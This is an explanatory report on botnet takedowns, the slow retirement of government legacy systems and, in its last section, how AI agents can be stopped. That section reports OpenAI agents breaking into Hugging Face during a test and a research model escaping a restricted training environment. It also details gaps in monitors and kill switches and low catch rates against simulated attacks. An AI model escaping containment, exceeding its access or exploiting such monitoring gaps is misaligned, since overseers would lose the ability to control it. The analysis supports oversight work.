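In April 2011 the US government went further against Coreflood, a botnet that recorded people's keystrokes for use in fraud. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* put the number of infected computers at more than two million. Prosecutors filed a civil complaint, seized 29 domain names and obtained a temporary restraining order. The order let them redirect infected machines to a substitute server and send them commands. Whenever a machine checked in for instructions, the server told Coreflood to stop running.

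The government asked only to stop Coreflood from running, not to delete it. "They didn't want to do the uninstall, just exit," said Barry Greene, whose non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium, ran the server. He called this "baby steps." The FBI's announcement, quoted in Krebs on Security's *U.S. Government Takes Down Coreflood Botnet* (2011), promised opt-out instructions for owners who wanted "to keep Coreflood running on their computers."

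The FBI asked victims for permission before deleting the software from their computers. By June it had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 victims, Krebs on Security (2011) reported. All 24 had agreed in writing, and none reported any harm. The average was nearly 800 commands per victim, so most victims were probably organisations with many computers. Written consent is practical when 24 signatures cover thousands of machines, but the FBI might have needed thousands of signatures for the same number of home computers.

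### The 2016 change to Rule 41

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs search warrants in federal cases. Until 2016, a judge could generally authorise a search only within her own district. The Justice Department's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not "Too Big to Investigate"* argued that under these rules, which dated from 1917, searching the computers in a nationwide botnet would take up to 94 identical applications at once, one for each federal district.

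An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2016 lets a single magistrate judge issue a warrant for remote searches in many districts. It applies in two situations. One is when a suspect has used technology to hide a computer's location. The other, which is the one that matters for botnets, has these conditions:

- The investigation concerns the offence of damaging computers without authorisation.
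- The damaged computers are in five or more districts.
- Some activity related to the crime may have occurred in the judge's own district.

Officers must make "reasonable efforts" to give the owner a copy of the warrant. In practice they have posted notices on the FBI's website and asked internet providers to tell their customers. A court can let them delay the notice, generally for up to 30 days.

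The Advisory Committee on Rules of Criminal Procedure (2015), which drafted the change, wrote that the rule only identifies which courts may consider an application, and that the constitutional requirements for a warrant "must still be met." The rule mentions searching computers and seizing or copying information, but not deleting anything. The FBI's application in the Snake case therefore treated a command that disables malware as a seizure of stored information.

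### Snake

Snake was spying software that a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, began using in 2004. Over nearly 20 years, the unit stole documents from hundreds of computer systems, including those of NATO governments, in at least 50 countries. The infected computers formed a peer-to-peer network. Most of them only relayed stolen data to Russia, and some of these relays were in the United States.

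The FBI first relied on victims' consent. Several American victims let agents examine their computers and monitor the traffic, which led them to other infected machines. But one victim agreed to a scan and then refused monitoring, another would not cooperate at all, and a third had gone out of business and thrown its computer away.

On 4 May 2023 the FBI applied to a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of New York for a warrant covering eight computers. They were in Oregon, South Carolina, Georgia, Connecticut and California, spread across five judicial districts, the minimum under the rule. None was in the judge's district, but she could hear the application because an infected computer had earlier been found there, on Long Island. The two victims who had refused had computers elsewhere, so the warrant apparently did not override either refusal.

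The FBI could have obtained five separate warrants for only eight computers, though it would have been inconvenient. It also wanted to act remotely because it needed to disable every copy at once and did not have enough Snake specialists to send to each site. If it cleaned the computers one by one, the Russians might notice, study the method and strengthen Snake against it. For the same reason, the FBI asked to delay telling the owners until as late as 3 June.

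The warrant authorised the FBI to connect to Snake on those computers and disable it. An FBI program called PERSEUS posed as the Russian operators and sent commands that made Snake stop and overwrite its own vital parts. According to Forry, tests had shown that the commands did not affect the host computer, and a machine without Snake would have ignored them. The Justice Department said afterwards that the operation did not fix any security flaws or remove other malware. It also warned that the Russians could get back in with passwords they had already stolen.

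The FBI did not seek approval to send the commands to computers abroad. Some foreign governments disabled Snake on machines in their own territory at the same time. For other victims abroad, the FBI notified the local authorities of the infections and advised them on removal. The affidavit does not explain this limit, but the reason is probably legal. Rule 41 now lets a judge in New York authorise a search in Oregon, but it cannot give her authority in another country, where the FBI's commands might themselves be an offence. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* describes the general rule that territorial boundaries limit police powers, even when the evidence is in several countries.

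### PlugX

French police took control of the PlugX infrastructure by July 2024. Sekoia then built a website where authorities in participating countries could see their infected machines and choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the website took a week to build and describes the campaign as technically straightforward but legally complex. The partners set up a legal framework and cleaned machines in ten countries. They sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses, or about 11 per address, perhaps because some machines checked in repeatedly or shared an address.

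Ten countries are a small fraction of the 170 or more where Sekoia had seen PlugX, though about 15 countries had over 80% of the infections. Sekoia's total of 2.5 million counts infections over time, so dividing 5,539 by it does not give the share of machines cleaned.

According to the Justice Department, the FBI tested the French commands and in August 2024 obtained the first of nine warrants from the federal court in eastern Pennsylvania. The last expired on 3 January 2025. Officers generally have 14 days to carry out a warrant, and nine in a row would cover 126 days, about the length of the American operation, so the FBI was probably renewing its permission every two weeks as more infected machines checked in.

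The first American warrant came 11 months after Sekoia discovered the server. Research and testing took some of that time, but the website took a week to build, which suggests that the technical work was not the main cause of the delay.

Most owners of the PlugX-infected machines had not given consent, unlike the Coreflood victims who had signed consent forms. Many of the machines were home computers, and SecurityWeek notes that their owners did not know about the operation.

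### Deleting software without the owner's consent

Civil liberties groups objected to the Rule 41 amendment before it took effect. CDT (2016), an American digital rights group, argued that it violates the Fourth Amendment, which requires a warrant to specify the place to be searched. The Open Technology Institute warned that one warrant from one judge could lead to the government hacking "thousands or even millions" of innocent people's computers. These people would face that risk because they were already victims of a crime.

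The Justice Department replied that the amendment only determines which court handles the application, and that the judge must still decide whether the description is specific enough. The description in the Snake case clearly was, because the application listed eight computers that the FBI had already confirmed were infected. It is harder to be that specific about thousands of home computers whose addresses keep changing.

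Searching a computer raises a more serious privacy objection than deleting one program from it. The Snake commands went only to Snake, and the FBI said the PlugX commands collected no content from the infected machines. But owners have to take this largely on trust, because the judge hears only the government's side before issuing the warrant, and the FBI has finished by the time an owner could object.

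The second worry is that the deletion could cause damage. The FBI tested its commands in both operations, but no test covers every combination of hardware and software. In the industrial plants that Carhart and Hoff described, a careless cleanup can stop production. The lack of reported damage from PlugX is weak evidence that the deletion was safe, because an owner whose computer failed that week would not have known that the FBI had changed something on it. The Coreflood result is more reassuring, since those 24 victims knew what was happening and when.

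The history gives some support to critics who worry about precedent. In 2011 the government deleted Coreflood only with the owners' written consent. Ten years later it deleted web shells from Exchange servers without asking the owners first, and by 2025 it had done the same with PlugX on thousands of computers. Each step was modest, and the next might be to install security patches remotely. That would prevent more reinfections, but it would also change software that the owner wants and depends on. The Justice Department has so far pointed out that operations like the one against Snake did not install patches.

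The argument for acting without the owner's consent is that infected machines harm other people. The owner of an American computer that relayed stolen NATO documents probably noticed nothing and lost little. If the FBI needed his consent, he could block a measure that mainly protected others. He might also never answer, like many owners of computers infected with Conficker. The government cannot ask thousands of strangers for permission without the malware's operator hearing about it.

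These arguments justify deletion best in a case like Snake, where the operator was still active and surprise was essential. They are weaker for PlugX, because French police already controlled its server when the FBI got its first warrant. The hackers had presumably lost that route to the machines, so there was less to keep secret. There were still reasons to delete PlugX, since it spreads through USB drives and someone else might have gained control of the server later. But the authorities could have notified owners first and given them a few weeks to opt out, as they did with Coreflood. Many notices would have gone unread, but the FBI could then have deleted PlugX from the machines whose owners had not opted out.

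### How borders add delay

Avalanche was a network of servers that criminals hired to run their malware and launder money. It had operated since at least 2010, and its clients controlled as many as 500,000 infected computers a day. The authorities announced its takedown in December 2016. According to the Justice Department's *Avalanche Network Dismantled in International Cyber Operation*, investigators and prosecutors from more than 40 jurisdictions took part, with arrests and searches in four countries.

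The operation seized, blocked or sinkholed more than 800,000 domains. A restraining order from a court in Pennsylvania covered only some of them, and registries around the world helped with the rest.

The announcement does not specify how much of the six years went on legal coordination. The investigators also had to understand a network in which layers of servers hid the ones the criminals used. But an operation like this has to wait until all the important partners are ready, because an early seizure in one country would warn the operators everywhere else. If each of 40 countries independently had a 95% chance of being ready on a given date, the chance that all 40 would be ready is only 13% (0.95⁴⁰). The organisers can go ahead without some of the less important countries.

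Getting evidence from another country adds to the wait. The usual method is mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to obtain the evidence under its own law. The Justice Department lists delays in this process among the main obstacles to botnet investigations. CDT objected that the amended Rule 41 would let American agents bypass the process by searching computers abroad.

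A more recent case took 21 months even though the countries involved cooperated. In June 2024 American authorities told France that some of the servers behind SocksEscort, a service that let criminals hide behind other people's internet connections, were in France. The Paris public prosecutor opened an investigation (Parquet de Paris, 2026). France, the United States and the Netherlands acted together on 11 March 2026, with help from five other countries.

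### International agreements

The main treaty on cybercrime is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which countries outside Europe can also join. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia is not a party. A second protocol to the convention would make it easier to get electronic evidence from other countries, including directly from service providers. Forty-eight countries, including the United States, had signed the protocol but not ratified it. It needs five ratifications to take effect and had four, from Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia.

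The United Nations adopted its own Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries have signed it, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. Only three have ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications. It would take effect 90 days after the 40th, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. National legislatures move slowly, so the convention is probably years from taking effect.

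The UN convention is also politically contested. Russia first proposed it, and Russia's early drafts alarmed civil society groups and large technology companies. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that countries failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for their future meetings, mainly because they disagreed about the role of non-governmental groups. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol, which Propp expects Russia to use to push for more control over information.

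These treaties could shorten the wait for evidence, but they mostly cover criminal investigations and prosecutions. They do not give one country's police a general power to change computers in another. If the FBI found Snake on a computer in a country that had joined all of them, it would still have to ask that country's authorities to remove the malware.

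## Why do organisations keep running systems they mean to retire?

Police need a warrant, and often a foreign government's help, to delete software from other people's computers. Organisations need neither to stop their own software, yet many run systems for decades after deciding to replace them. The best public evidence on this comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress.

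### The 2025 audit

The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically report spending about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. GAO asked 24 large agencies to name the three old systems they each most needed to modernise, and received 69 names for its report *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). It scored each system on 16 attributes, such as age, running cost and security risk, and selected the 11 with the highest scores. The public version leaves out the systems' names to avoid giving hackers a list of targets.

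The 11 systems were between 23 and 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Eight used outdated programming languages, such as COBOL, which dates from 1959. Four had hardware or software that the manufacturer no longer supported, and seven had known security vulnerabilities. The Environmental Protection Agency could not fix the vulnerabilities in its system without modernising it.

GAO expects a modernisation plan to include milestone dates, a description of the work, and a decision about what will happen to the old system. Only the plans at Homeland Security, the Interior and the Environmental Protection Agency had all three. Six other systems had incomplete plans, and the systems at Defense and Energy had no plan. Agencies had already started work on seven of the eight systems that lacked a complete plan.

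In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the White House budget office make agencies identify the systems they needed to replace. The budget office had not done so by 2025, so GAO asked Congress to require replacement plans by law. Congress had not acted by February 2026.

### What became of the ten systems named in 2019

GAO had drawn up a similar list of ten systems six years earlier, in *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019). By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of them. FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025) identifies the three agencies as the Department of Defense, the Small Business Administration and the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employees' records and pensions. Four more projects were due to finish within a few years and two in five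 years or more. The Homeland Security project had no completion date.

In 2019, only three of the ten agencies had a full plan for disposing of the old system. Two of those three had finished replacing it by 2025, compared with one of the other seven. This fits GAO's view that planning helps, but with ten systems, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to planning about 18% of the time. The Office of Personnel Management finished even though GAO had still not seen a complete plan from it in May 2023. The systems' ages may also explain the difference. The three systems that agencies replaced were 14, 17 and 34 years old in 2019, while none of the four oldest, all at least 45, had been replaced.

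### Plans that leave out the old system

An agency can plan a new system in detail without planning to switch off the old one. In August 2022 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, had nine projects to replace old systems. All nine had milestones and a description of the work, but six had no plan for disposing of the old system, according to GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements* (2023). Officials said they would plan for disposal "at the appropriate time" but did not say when that would be.

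The IRS's plans had improved by September 2024. Of its 15 projects with an old system to retire, ten had plans that fully covered the retirement, three had plans that partly covered it and two had plans that didn't cover it at all, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). But in March 2025 the agency paused its whole modernisation programme to reconsider its priorities.

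One of the paused projects had already moved its users to a new case management system, on which the IRS had spent $634 million by September 2024. In March 2025, officials told GAO that every user of the old systems had switched and that they were seeking approval to retire those systems on 30 June 2026. Two months later they said the agency was re-evaluating its investments, which left the retirement date in doubt even though the old systems had no remaining users.

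The agency's most important old system is the Individual Master File, the authoritative record of individual taxpayers' accounts. It was about 60 years old in 2023. The IRS began the current effort to replace it in 2009 and had spent $2 billion by September 2024. The expected completion date has changed repeatedly:

| Date | Expected completion |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2030 |
| January 2023 | Unknown, after the IRS suspended two essential projects |
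| April 2023 | Fiscal year 2028 |
| March 2025 | Work paused |
| June 2026 | IRS still developing a new approach to modernisation |

The agency's quarterly reports to Congress made this kind of delay hard to see. GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Planning and Improve Reporting for Its Modernization Programs* (2024) describes an investment that was within its schedule estimates in 2019 and 2020, although one milestone had slipped nine years, from 2014 to 2023. The IRS had changed the plan several times, and its reports compared progress only with the latest version.

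The General Services Administration, which manages the systems that record federal purchases, did better. By May 2025 it had consolidated and retired 10 of its 13 old systems, according to GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025), but it had no plan or timetable for the last three. One of these was the main database of federal contracts, in which agencies recorded about $755 billion of commitments in fiscal year 2024. The agency retired one of the three in February 2026 and expects to retire the others, including the contracts database, in fiscal years 2027 and 2029, though its plan for those two was still a draft in April 2026.

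### What makes an old system hard to switch off

An owner may not know everything that relies on the system. GAO reports that virtually all IRS applications depend directly or indirectly on the Individual Master File's output. The indirect connections are harder to find. Suppose a program written in 1994 collects a file every night from another program, which gets its data from the master file, and the person who arranged this retired long ago. The surest way to discover the connection is to switch the master file off and see what breaks, which the IRS can hardly do while it is sending out refunds. People also keep adding connections for as long as a system runs. Companies that retire AI models face the same problem with customers who have built products on them.

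The people who understand old systems are retiring. Walsh (2023), in *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems*, told Congress that the Social Security Administration had rehired retired employees to maintain its COBOL programs. A shortage of COBOL programmers can slow an agency's move away from COBOL, even though it is also a reason to move sooner, because the replacement's designers need someone who can explain what the old program does. The Office of Personnel Management extended two milestones for a new financial system by a year, partly because its staff did not know enough about the old one. The IRS had similar shortages, and has since lost 23% of its technology staff, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*.

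The old code may be the only complete record of the organisation's rules. A payroll program might have a special pension deduction for employees hired before 1984. The law is on paper, but the department's treatment of someone who left in 1990 and came back twice may exist only as a few lines of COBOL that a programmer added after a complaint. If the new system's designers miss those lines among what may be millions of others, it will pay some people the wrong amount, and it may be months before anyone notices. An organisation can have the same problem with data if only the old program can read its records.

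To catch such errors, a careful owner runs both systems on the same cases for a while and compares the results. The owner pays for both systems during this period, and each unexplained difference is a reason to extend it. Delays to the new system also keep the old one running longer. Walsh reports that delays in a Department of Education student aid project affected its ability to retire two old systems, and that keeping one of them longer than planned would cost at least $26.5 million.

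Yearly budgets favour the old system too. An agency already has money for maintenance in its budget, and everyone can see what would happen if it stopped paying. A replacement needs a lot of money over several years before it is useful, and a new leader or a tight budget can interrupt it at any point. When GAO asked in 2019 why modernisation plans were missing or incomplete, the IRS cited budget constraints, and the Office of Personnel Management cited changes of leadership and uncertain funding.

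Delays can also happen when an agency has several years' funding, because it may run short of staff or change its mind. In 2022 Congress gave the IRS about $4.8 billion to modernise its systems, available until 2031. In fiscal year 2024 the agency spent $512 million less than planned on its modernisation programmes, largely because of delayed contracts and unfilled jobs. It then paused the programmes with money still available.

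The final obstacle is that officials risk more blame for switching a system off than for leaving it on. An official who retires a system on Friday will be blamed if pensions go unpaid on Monday. If she leaves it running and it fails four years later, people will blame its age, and she may have another job by then. The audits do not measure how much this matters, and officials are unlikely to give it as a reason. Fear of blame would explain why the IRS put off so many of its retirement plans even though it had no trouble planning the new systems.

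Leaving an old system in place can also cause an outage. In June 2015, a hardware failure in the State Department's old systems stopped visa processing for 13 days and created a backlog of 650,000 visas.

### How long a replacement takes to pay for itself

Even an owner who knows exactly what to build may find that replacement is a poor investment for the first decade. In an invented example, an old system costs $10 million a year to run. A new one would cost $60 million to build and $4 million a year to run, and the owner would run both for two years before switching the old one off. The owner would have paid for the old system in those two years anyway, so the extra outlay is the building cost plus two years of running the new system:

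60 + (2 × 4) = $68 million

After the switch, the owner saves $6 million a year (10 − 4), so the project pays for itself about 11 years later (68 / 6). By then, few of the officials who approved it will still be in their jobs.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Years to pay back after the switch |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3 |
| Building costs 50% more than planned | 16.3 |
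| Both systems run for five years instead of two | 13.3 |
| The old system's running cost would have risen 5% a year after the switch | 8.4 |
| The owner never switches the old system off | Never |

In the last case, the owner spends $60 million and its yearly costs rise from $10 million to $14 million. GAO cares so much about a plan for the old system because all the savings come from switching it off.

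Replacing a system can cost far more than first estimated. The National Taxpayers Union believes that one of the unnamed systems in the 2025 audit is the IRS's Business Master File, the record of business taxpayers, which costs $332 million a year to run. The IRS first estimated that a replacement would cost $549 million, but an independent assessment in April 2024 put the cost at $1.25 billion.

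Actual savings can also fall short. Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to help agencies pay for replacements outside the yearly budget. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) found that the fund had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 projects by June 2025. Twenty-four of these were expected to save a total of about $1.06 billion and had saved $13.5 million so far, though nearly all the savings were not due in full until fiscal year 2027 or later. Another 37 had aims such as better security and were never expected to save money. Six completed projects had expected savings and had run long enough to judge, and four of them had missed their targets or were on course to.

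The worst shortfall in savings was at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which used $13.9 million from the fund to move its programs off an old mainframe (a large central computer). The department expected to save about $48 million by 2029, and Walsh told Congress in 2023 that projected savings were about $8 million a year. Leaving the mainframe cut some annual costs, but in March 2026 officials told GAO that moving to rented cloud computers had cost more than expected and that the project would save nothing overall.

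Some old systems cost so much to run that the decision to retire them should be easier. According to a statement at a U.S. Senate hearing during the 2021–22 Congress, the Office of Personnel Management was spending $45 million a year on a 34-year-old system when a modern one would cost $10 million. This was probably the system on GAO's 2019 list that the office had finished modernising by February 2025. The potential saving may help explain why the office finished the work despite lacking a complete plan, but it still took years.

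### Windows 10 after the end of support

Owners of ordinary computers face a smaller version of the same choice. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Computers running it still worked, but owners who did not join an extended update scheme would no longer get security patches.

A year after support for Windows 10 ended, it still accounted for almost 28% of desktop web traffic worldwide, according to a Dutch trade article, *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026). The article also cites Lansweeper, which tracks devices on business networks and found Windows 10 on about one in six Windows devices. The two figures differ partly because the first includes home computers. Lansweeper found an average of 1,903 known unfixed vulnerabilities on Windows 10 devices, compared with 652 on Windows 11 devices, which suggests that the risk of keeping Windows 10 is considerable.

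Businesses moved off Windows 10 quickly at first. PCWPlus' *Még mindig nagyon sokan használnak Windows 10-et* reports that Windows 10's share of the devices Lansweeper tracks fell from about 50% in mid-2025 to 18.6% in June 2026. The decline then slowed, and the share was 16.9% in July. Lansweeper's explanation is that the easy migrations are done, and the remaining devices either can't be migrated or have owners who won't migrate them. The decline of the Conficker worm probably slowed for a similar reason.

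Businesses that delay replacing Windows 10 pay Microsoft more each year for security updates. The second year costs €130 per device, twice as much as the first, and the price will double again for the third. According to the Dutch article, a firm with 25 remaining Windows 10 computers would pay over €14,000 extra to wait two more years, and would still have to replace them. Update fees make up €9,750 of that, or 25 × (€130 + €260), and most of the rest is presumably the rising price of new computers. The article is written for companies that sell technology services, which benefit when customers upgrade, but Microsoft sets the fees.

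The rising price seems to be having an effect. *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) reports that the cost of staying is now the main reason people switch. But Microsoft has also given some users more time by extending support into 2027. After the announcement, 68% of respondents to a Windows Central poll said they would stay on Windows 10, according to *Microsoft keeps Windows 10 alive longer* (Okemwa, 2026). Readers of a Windows news site who choose to answer a poll are not typical computer users, so the share among all Windows 10 users could be quite different. Still, owners who expect a deadline to move have less reason to meet it. But if Microsoft refuses an extension, many people will carry on without patches and become easier to attack.

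### A retirement that worked

For the 2019 audit, the 24 agencies also nominated 94 modernisations from the previous five years as successes. The auditors asked the agencies' inspectors general whether any audits contradicted the claims, then described five of the modernisations.

One was an Air Force system for managing supplies and equipment. In April 2015 the Air Force began translating millions of lines of COBOL into Java, a newer language that many more programmers know. It completed the move in February 2018. It shut down the old system earlier than expected, which avoided $11 million in hosting costs, and it reported avoiding another $25 million a year after that.

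GAO does not analyse why this project succeeded, but two features probably helped. Translating a program carries over its rules, including undocumented ones, so the Air Force did not have to rediscover them all and design a system from scratch. (The disadvantage is that a translated program may keep the old one's awkward design.) The Air Force also had a strong reason to finish, because at $25 million a year, each month of delay would have cost it about $2 million.

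The Department of Education took a different approach to retiring a system for combining student loans. Starting in 2012, it moved the work to another system it already ran, and by June 2016 it had switched off the old one. This avoided much of the cost and risk of building a replacement. The General Services Administration also consolidated systems when it retired its first ten. Both approaches work only when another system can take over the job, and no other IRS system could easily take over from the Individual Master File.

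The agencies themselves reported these cases as successes and estimated the benefits. The cases show that an agency can retire an old system, but not how often agencies succeed.

### When keeping an old system is the right choice

Old software can be reliable. A program that has calculated pensions correctly for 40 years has had most of its errors found and fixed, while its replacement will have new ones. Old programs can also run on newer machines. The Treasury system on the 2019 list was 51 years old, but its oldest hardware was four years old, and the department rated its security risk as moderately low. Kevin Walsh, who oversaw the 2025 audit, said he did not want the government to have "the newest, flashiest tech" (GAO, *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?*, 2025).

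Replacement can also cost more than it saves. The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that modernising some of its systems would cost more than the projected maintenance. In the invented example, if the organisation will need the system for only eight years after the switch, the replacement saves $48 million and costs $68 million, so keeping the old system is $20 million cheaper. Some owners have little choice. The Department of Energy has to maintain several old systems connected with nuclear waste storage.

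An owner can reduce the risk of an old system without replacing it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put computers with unsupported operating systems on isolated networks or disconnected them entirely. This makes remote attacks much harder, but as Walsh notes, someone can still introduce malicious software through a USB device. Isolation is also no use for a system that must exchange data with hundreds of others.

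The case for keeping a system usually gets weaker with time. Spare parts run out, new vulnerabilities go unfixed, and staff who understand the code leave before they can explain it to the designers of a replacement. Waiting can therefore make replacing the system harder and more expensive, even if each year's decision to wait was reasonable.

The argument also applies less to the systems in GAO's audits than to old systems in general, because the agencies named those 69 systems as the ones they most needed to modernise. They may have been right to wait in a particular year, when money was short or staff were busy, but most had already concluded that the system should be retired.

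## Who can stop an AI agent today?

An agency that owns a payroll system can stop all of it, if it accepts the consequences. An AI agent often has parts at several companies, and each company can stop only its own part. If a business cancels its access to the model behind an agent, some of the agent's work may continue.

### The parts of an agent

Besides the model and the program that calls it, an agent needs accounts, such as a mailbox or a customer database login, to do anything useful. Each account has a credential, which may be a password or a long secret code called a token. Some tokens stay valid for months. Many agents also store notes between sessions about what they have done and what remains. Some have scheduled tasks, which are instructions for an ordinary computer to start something at a set time.

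Who can stop each part of an agent depends on who hosts it. When someone gives an agent a job through the developer's website, the developer usually hosts every part. A business may instead run the program on its own machines and pay the developer for each request to the model. Or it can download an open-weight model and run that too.

| Part | Developer hosts everything | Customer runs the program and rents the model | Customer runs an open-weight model |
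|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Developer | Customer |
| Program that calls the model | Developer, and usually the customer | Customer | Customer |
| Stored notes and scheduled tasks | Developer, and usually the customer | Customer | Customer |
| Accounts on other services | Customer or the service | Customer or the service | Customer or the service |

If a customer rents its machines from a cloud company, that company can also switch them off. The developer doesn't control accounts on other services in any of the three arrangements. For example, it can stop its model from writing more emails, but only the customer or the email provider can close the email account.

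### A company that cancels only the model

In an invented example, a firm that sells kitchen equipment uses an agent to reorder stock. The firm runs the program on its own server and rents the model. Over a year, its staff have given the agent a mailbox, access to the stock database and a login to a supplier's ordering site, which has the firm's card on file. The server has two scheduled tasks. One starts the agent at 2 a.m. with the day's sales figures. The other runs a short script the agent wrote in March to order 20 blenders whenever the database shows fewer than ten.

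In October the agent orders the wrong ovens, and the manager cancels the firm's access to the model. That night the program starts, requests a next step from the model and gets an error message, so the agent stops, as she intended.

The blender script doesn't need a model, so it runs as usual. Blenders take five days to arrive, and the database counts them only on arrival, so the script places a new order every night until the first delivery. The agent used to read the supplier's confirmation emails each morning and cancel the duplicates. Without the agent, the firm buys 100 blenders instead of 20. The 80 extra blenders cost $4,800, at $60 each.

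The login to the supplier's site also still works, so the script can use it, and so can anyone who steals the login. The agent's notes are still on the server. If a colleague rents another model in December and connects it to the same program, the agent will resume its old to-do list, which may include the ovens.

To stop the agent completely, the manager would have had to disable both scheduled tasks, end the program, revoke the three credentials, cancel its access to the model and check what it had already ordered. These steps aren't difficult, but the manager has to know that the blender script exists, and perhaps nobody wrote it down. Similarly, nobody at the IRS may know every program that depends on its master file. A firm with an inventory of its agents, including each one's accounts and scheduled tasks, could do all this in an afternoon, while other firms would have to search their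 servers and ask around.

### Stopping a model that a customer rents

Developers are building ways to interrupt customers' agents, but the only part of an agent they can act on is the model. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misread its instructions in sensitive matters, such as deleting data. If the system finds a possible problem, it can block further requests to the model from that conversation.

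The review runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent may finish a harmful action before the refusal comes, and the refusal does not undo it. The customer's program also keeps running after the refusal. OpenAI tells customers to make the program stop sending actions, keep the records and show the error to whoever is responsible for the task. OpenAI can't see whether they have done so. Its alerts can confirm that it has registered a block, but OpenAI warns in its documentation that this does not confirm the agent has stopped.

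OpenAI's ability to block an agent's conversation depends on how the customer's program sends its requests. OpenAI must recognise the next request as part of the same conversation, which only some kinds of request allow. For other kinds, it can alert the customer but does not stop the agent automatically. This system does not cover requests sent through an interface called Chat Completions, though other safety checks still apply to them.

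False alarms are a problem too. OpenAI says that the monitoring can flag legitimate activity, and the company offers no general way to resume a conversation that the system has stopped. A developer that blocked customers' agents whenever it had any doubt would ruin a lot of legitimate work.

### How OpenAI stops its own research models

A developer has the most control over agents it runs itself, in training and testing. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a stricter procedure.

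Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the agent did and any available reasoning. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

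This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. OpenAI requires it for training and evaluation runs in which its stronger models use tools, and for all tool use by Astra, the most capable model the post describes. The company previously monitored only the runs it considered riskiest.

On 20 September, when the procedure was about a month old, a research model got out of a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff had to end the run by hand about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they took about five times as long as it allowed. It is unclear why, but they may have assumed that the automatic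 shutdown had worked.

By November OpenAI had a new system, Control Room, for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains that the monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from the model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The delay comes from a temporary store of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

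If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it works again. 凤凰网 reports that this protection covers all research on frontier (the most advanced) models, and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. This solves part of the September problem, because a broken Control Room would now stop the model. But the model would still keep running if the monitoring system failed to send the job's number.

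The 35 seconds also start only after a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. In August OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up a concern. With another 30 minutes for staff to investigate, OpenAI could meet every target and a job could still run for about an hour. September's alert came faster, and if the person who acknowledged it had been able to use Control Room immediately, the run would have ended less than 20 minutes after it went wrong.

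Automating the decision to stop an AI can shorten the wait. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides its safeguards into three stages: research, use by staff and use by the public. At the research stage, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects internet access, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic rule suits training because the model has no legitimate reason to be online. It would suit customers' agents much less well, since most of them need the internet to do their jobs.

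The 35-second figure does not apply to the models the public uses, which run on a separate, more centralised system. OpenAI says that system has its own arrangements for taking a model out of service.

### What outsiders have tested

Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. That may be true, but OpenAI designed this monitoring after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

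Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published less flattering figures. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced, describes 40 simulated attacks, each of which its automated monitoring examined ten times. Axios reports that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour, missed half of the attacks all ten times, and caught only eight every time. The 50% is therefore probably the share of attacks that it caught at least once. Its chance of catching an attack on a single try must have been lower, between 23% and 47%. The eight attacks account for 80 detections and the 12 that it caught sometimes account for 12 to 108, which makes 92 to 188 detections in 400 tries.

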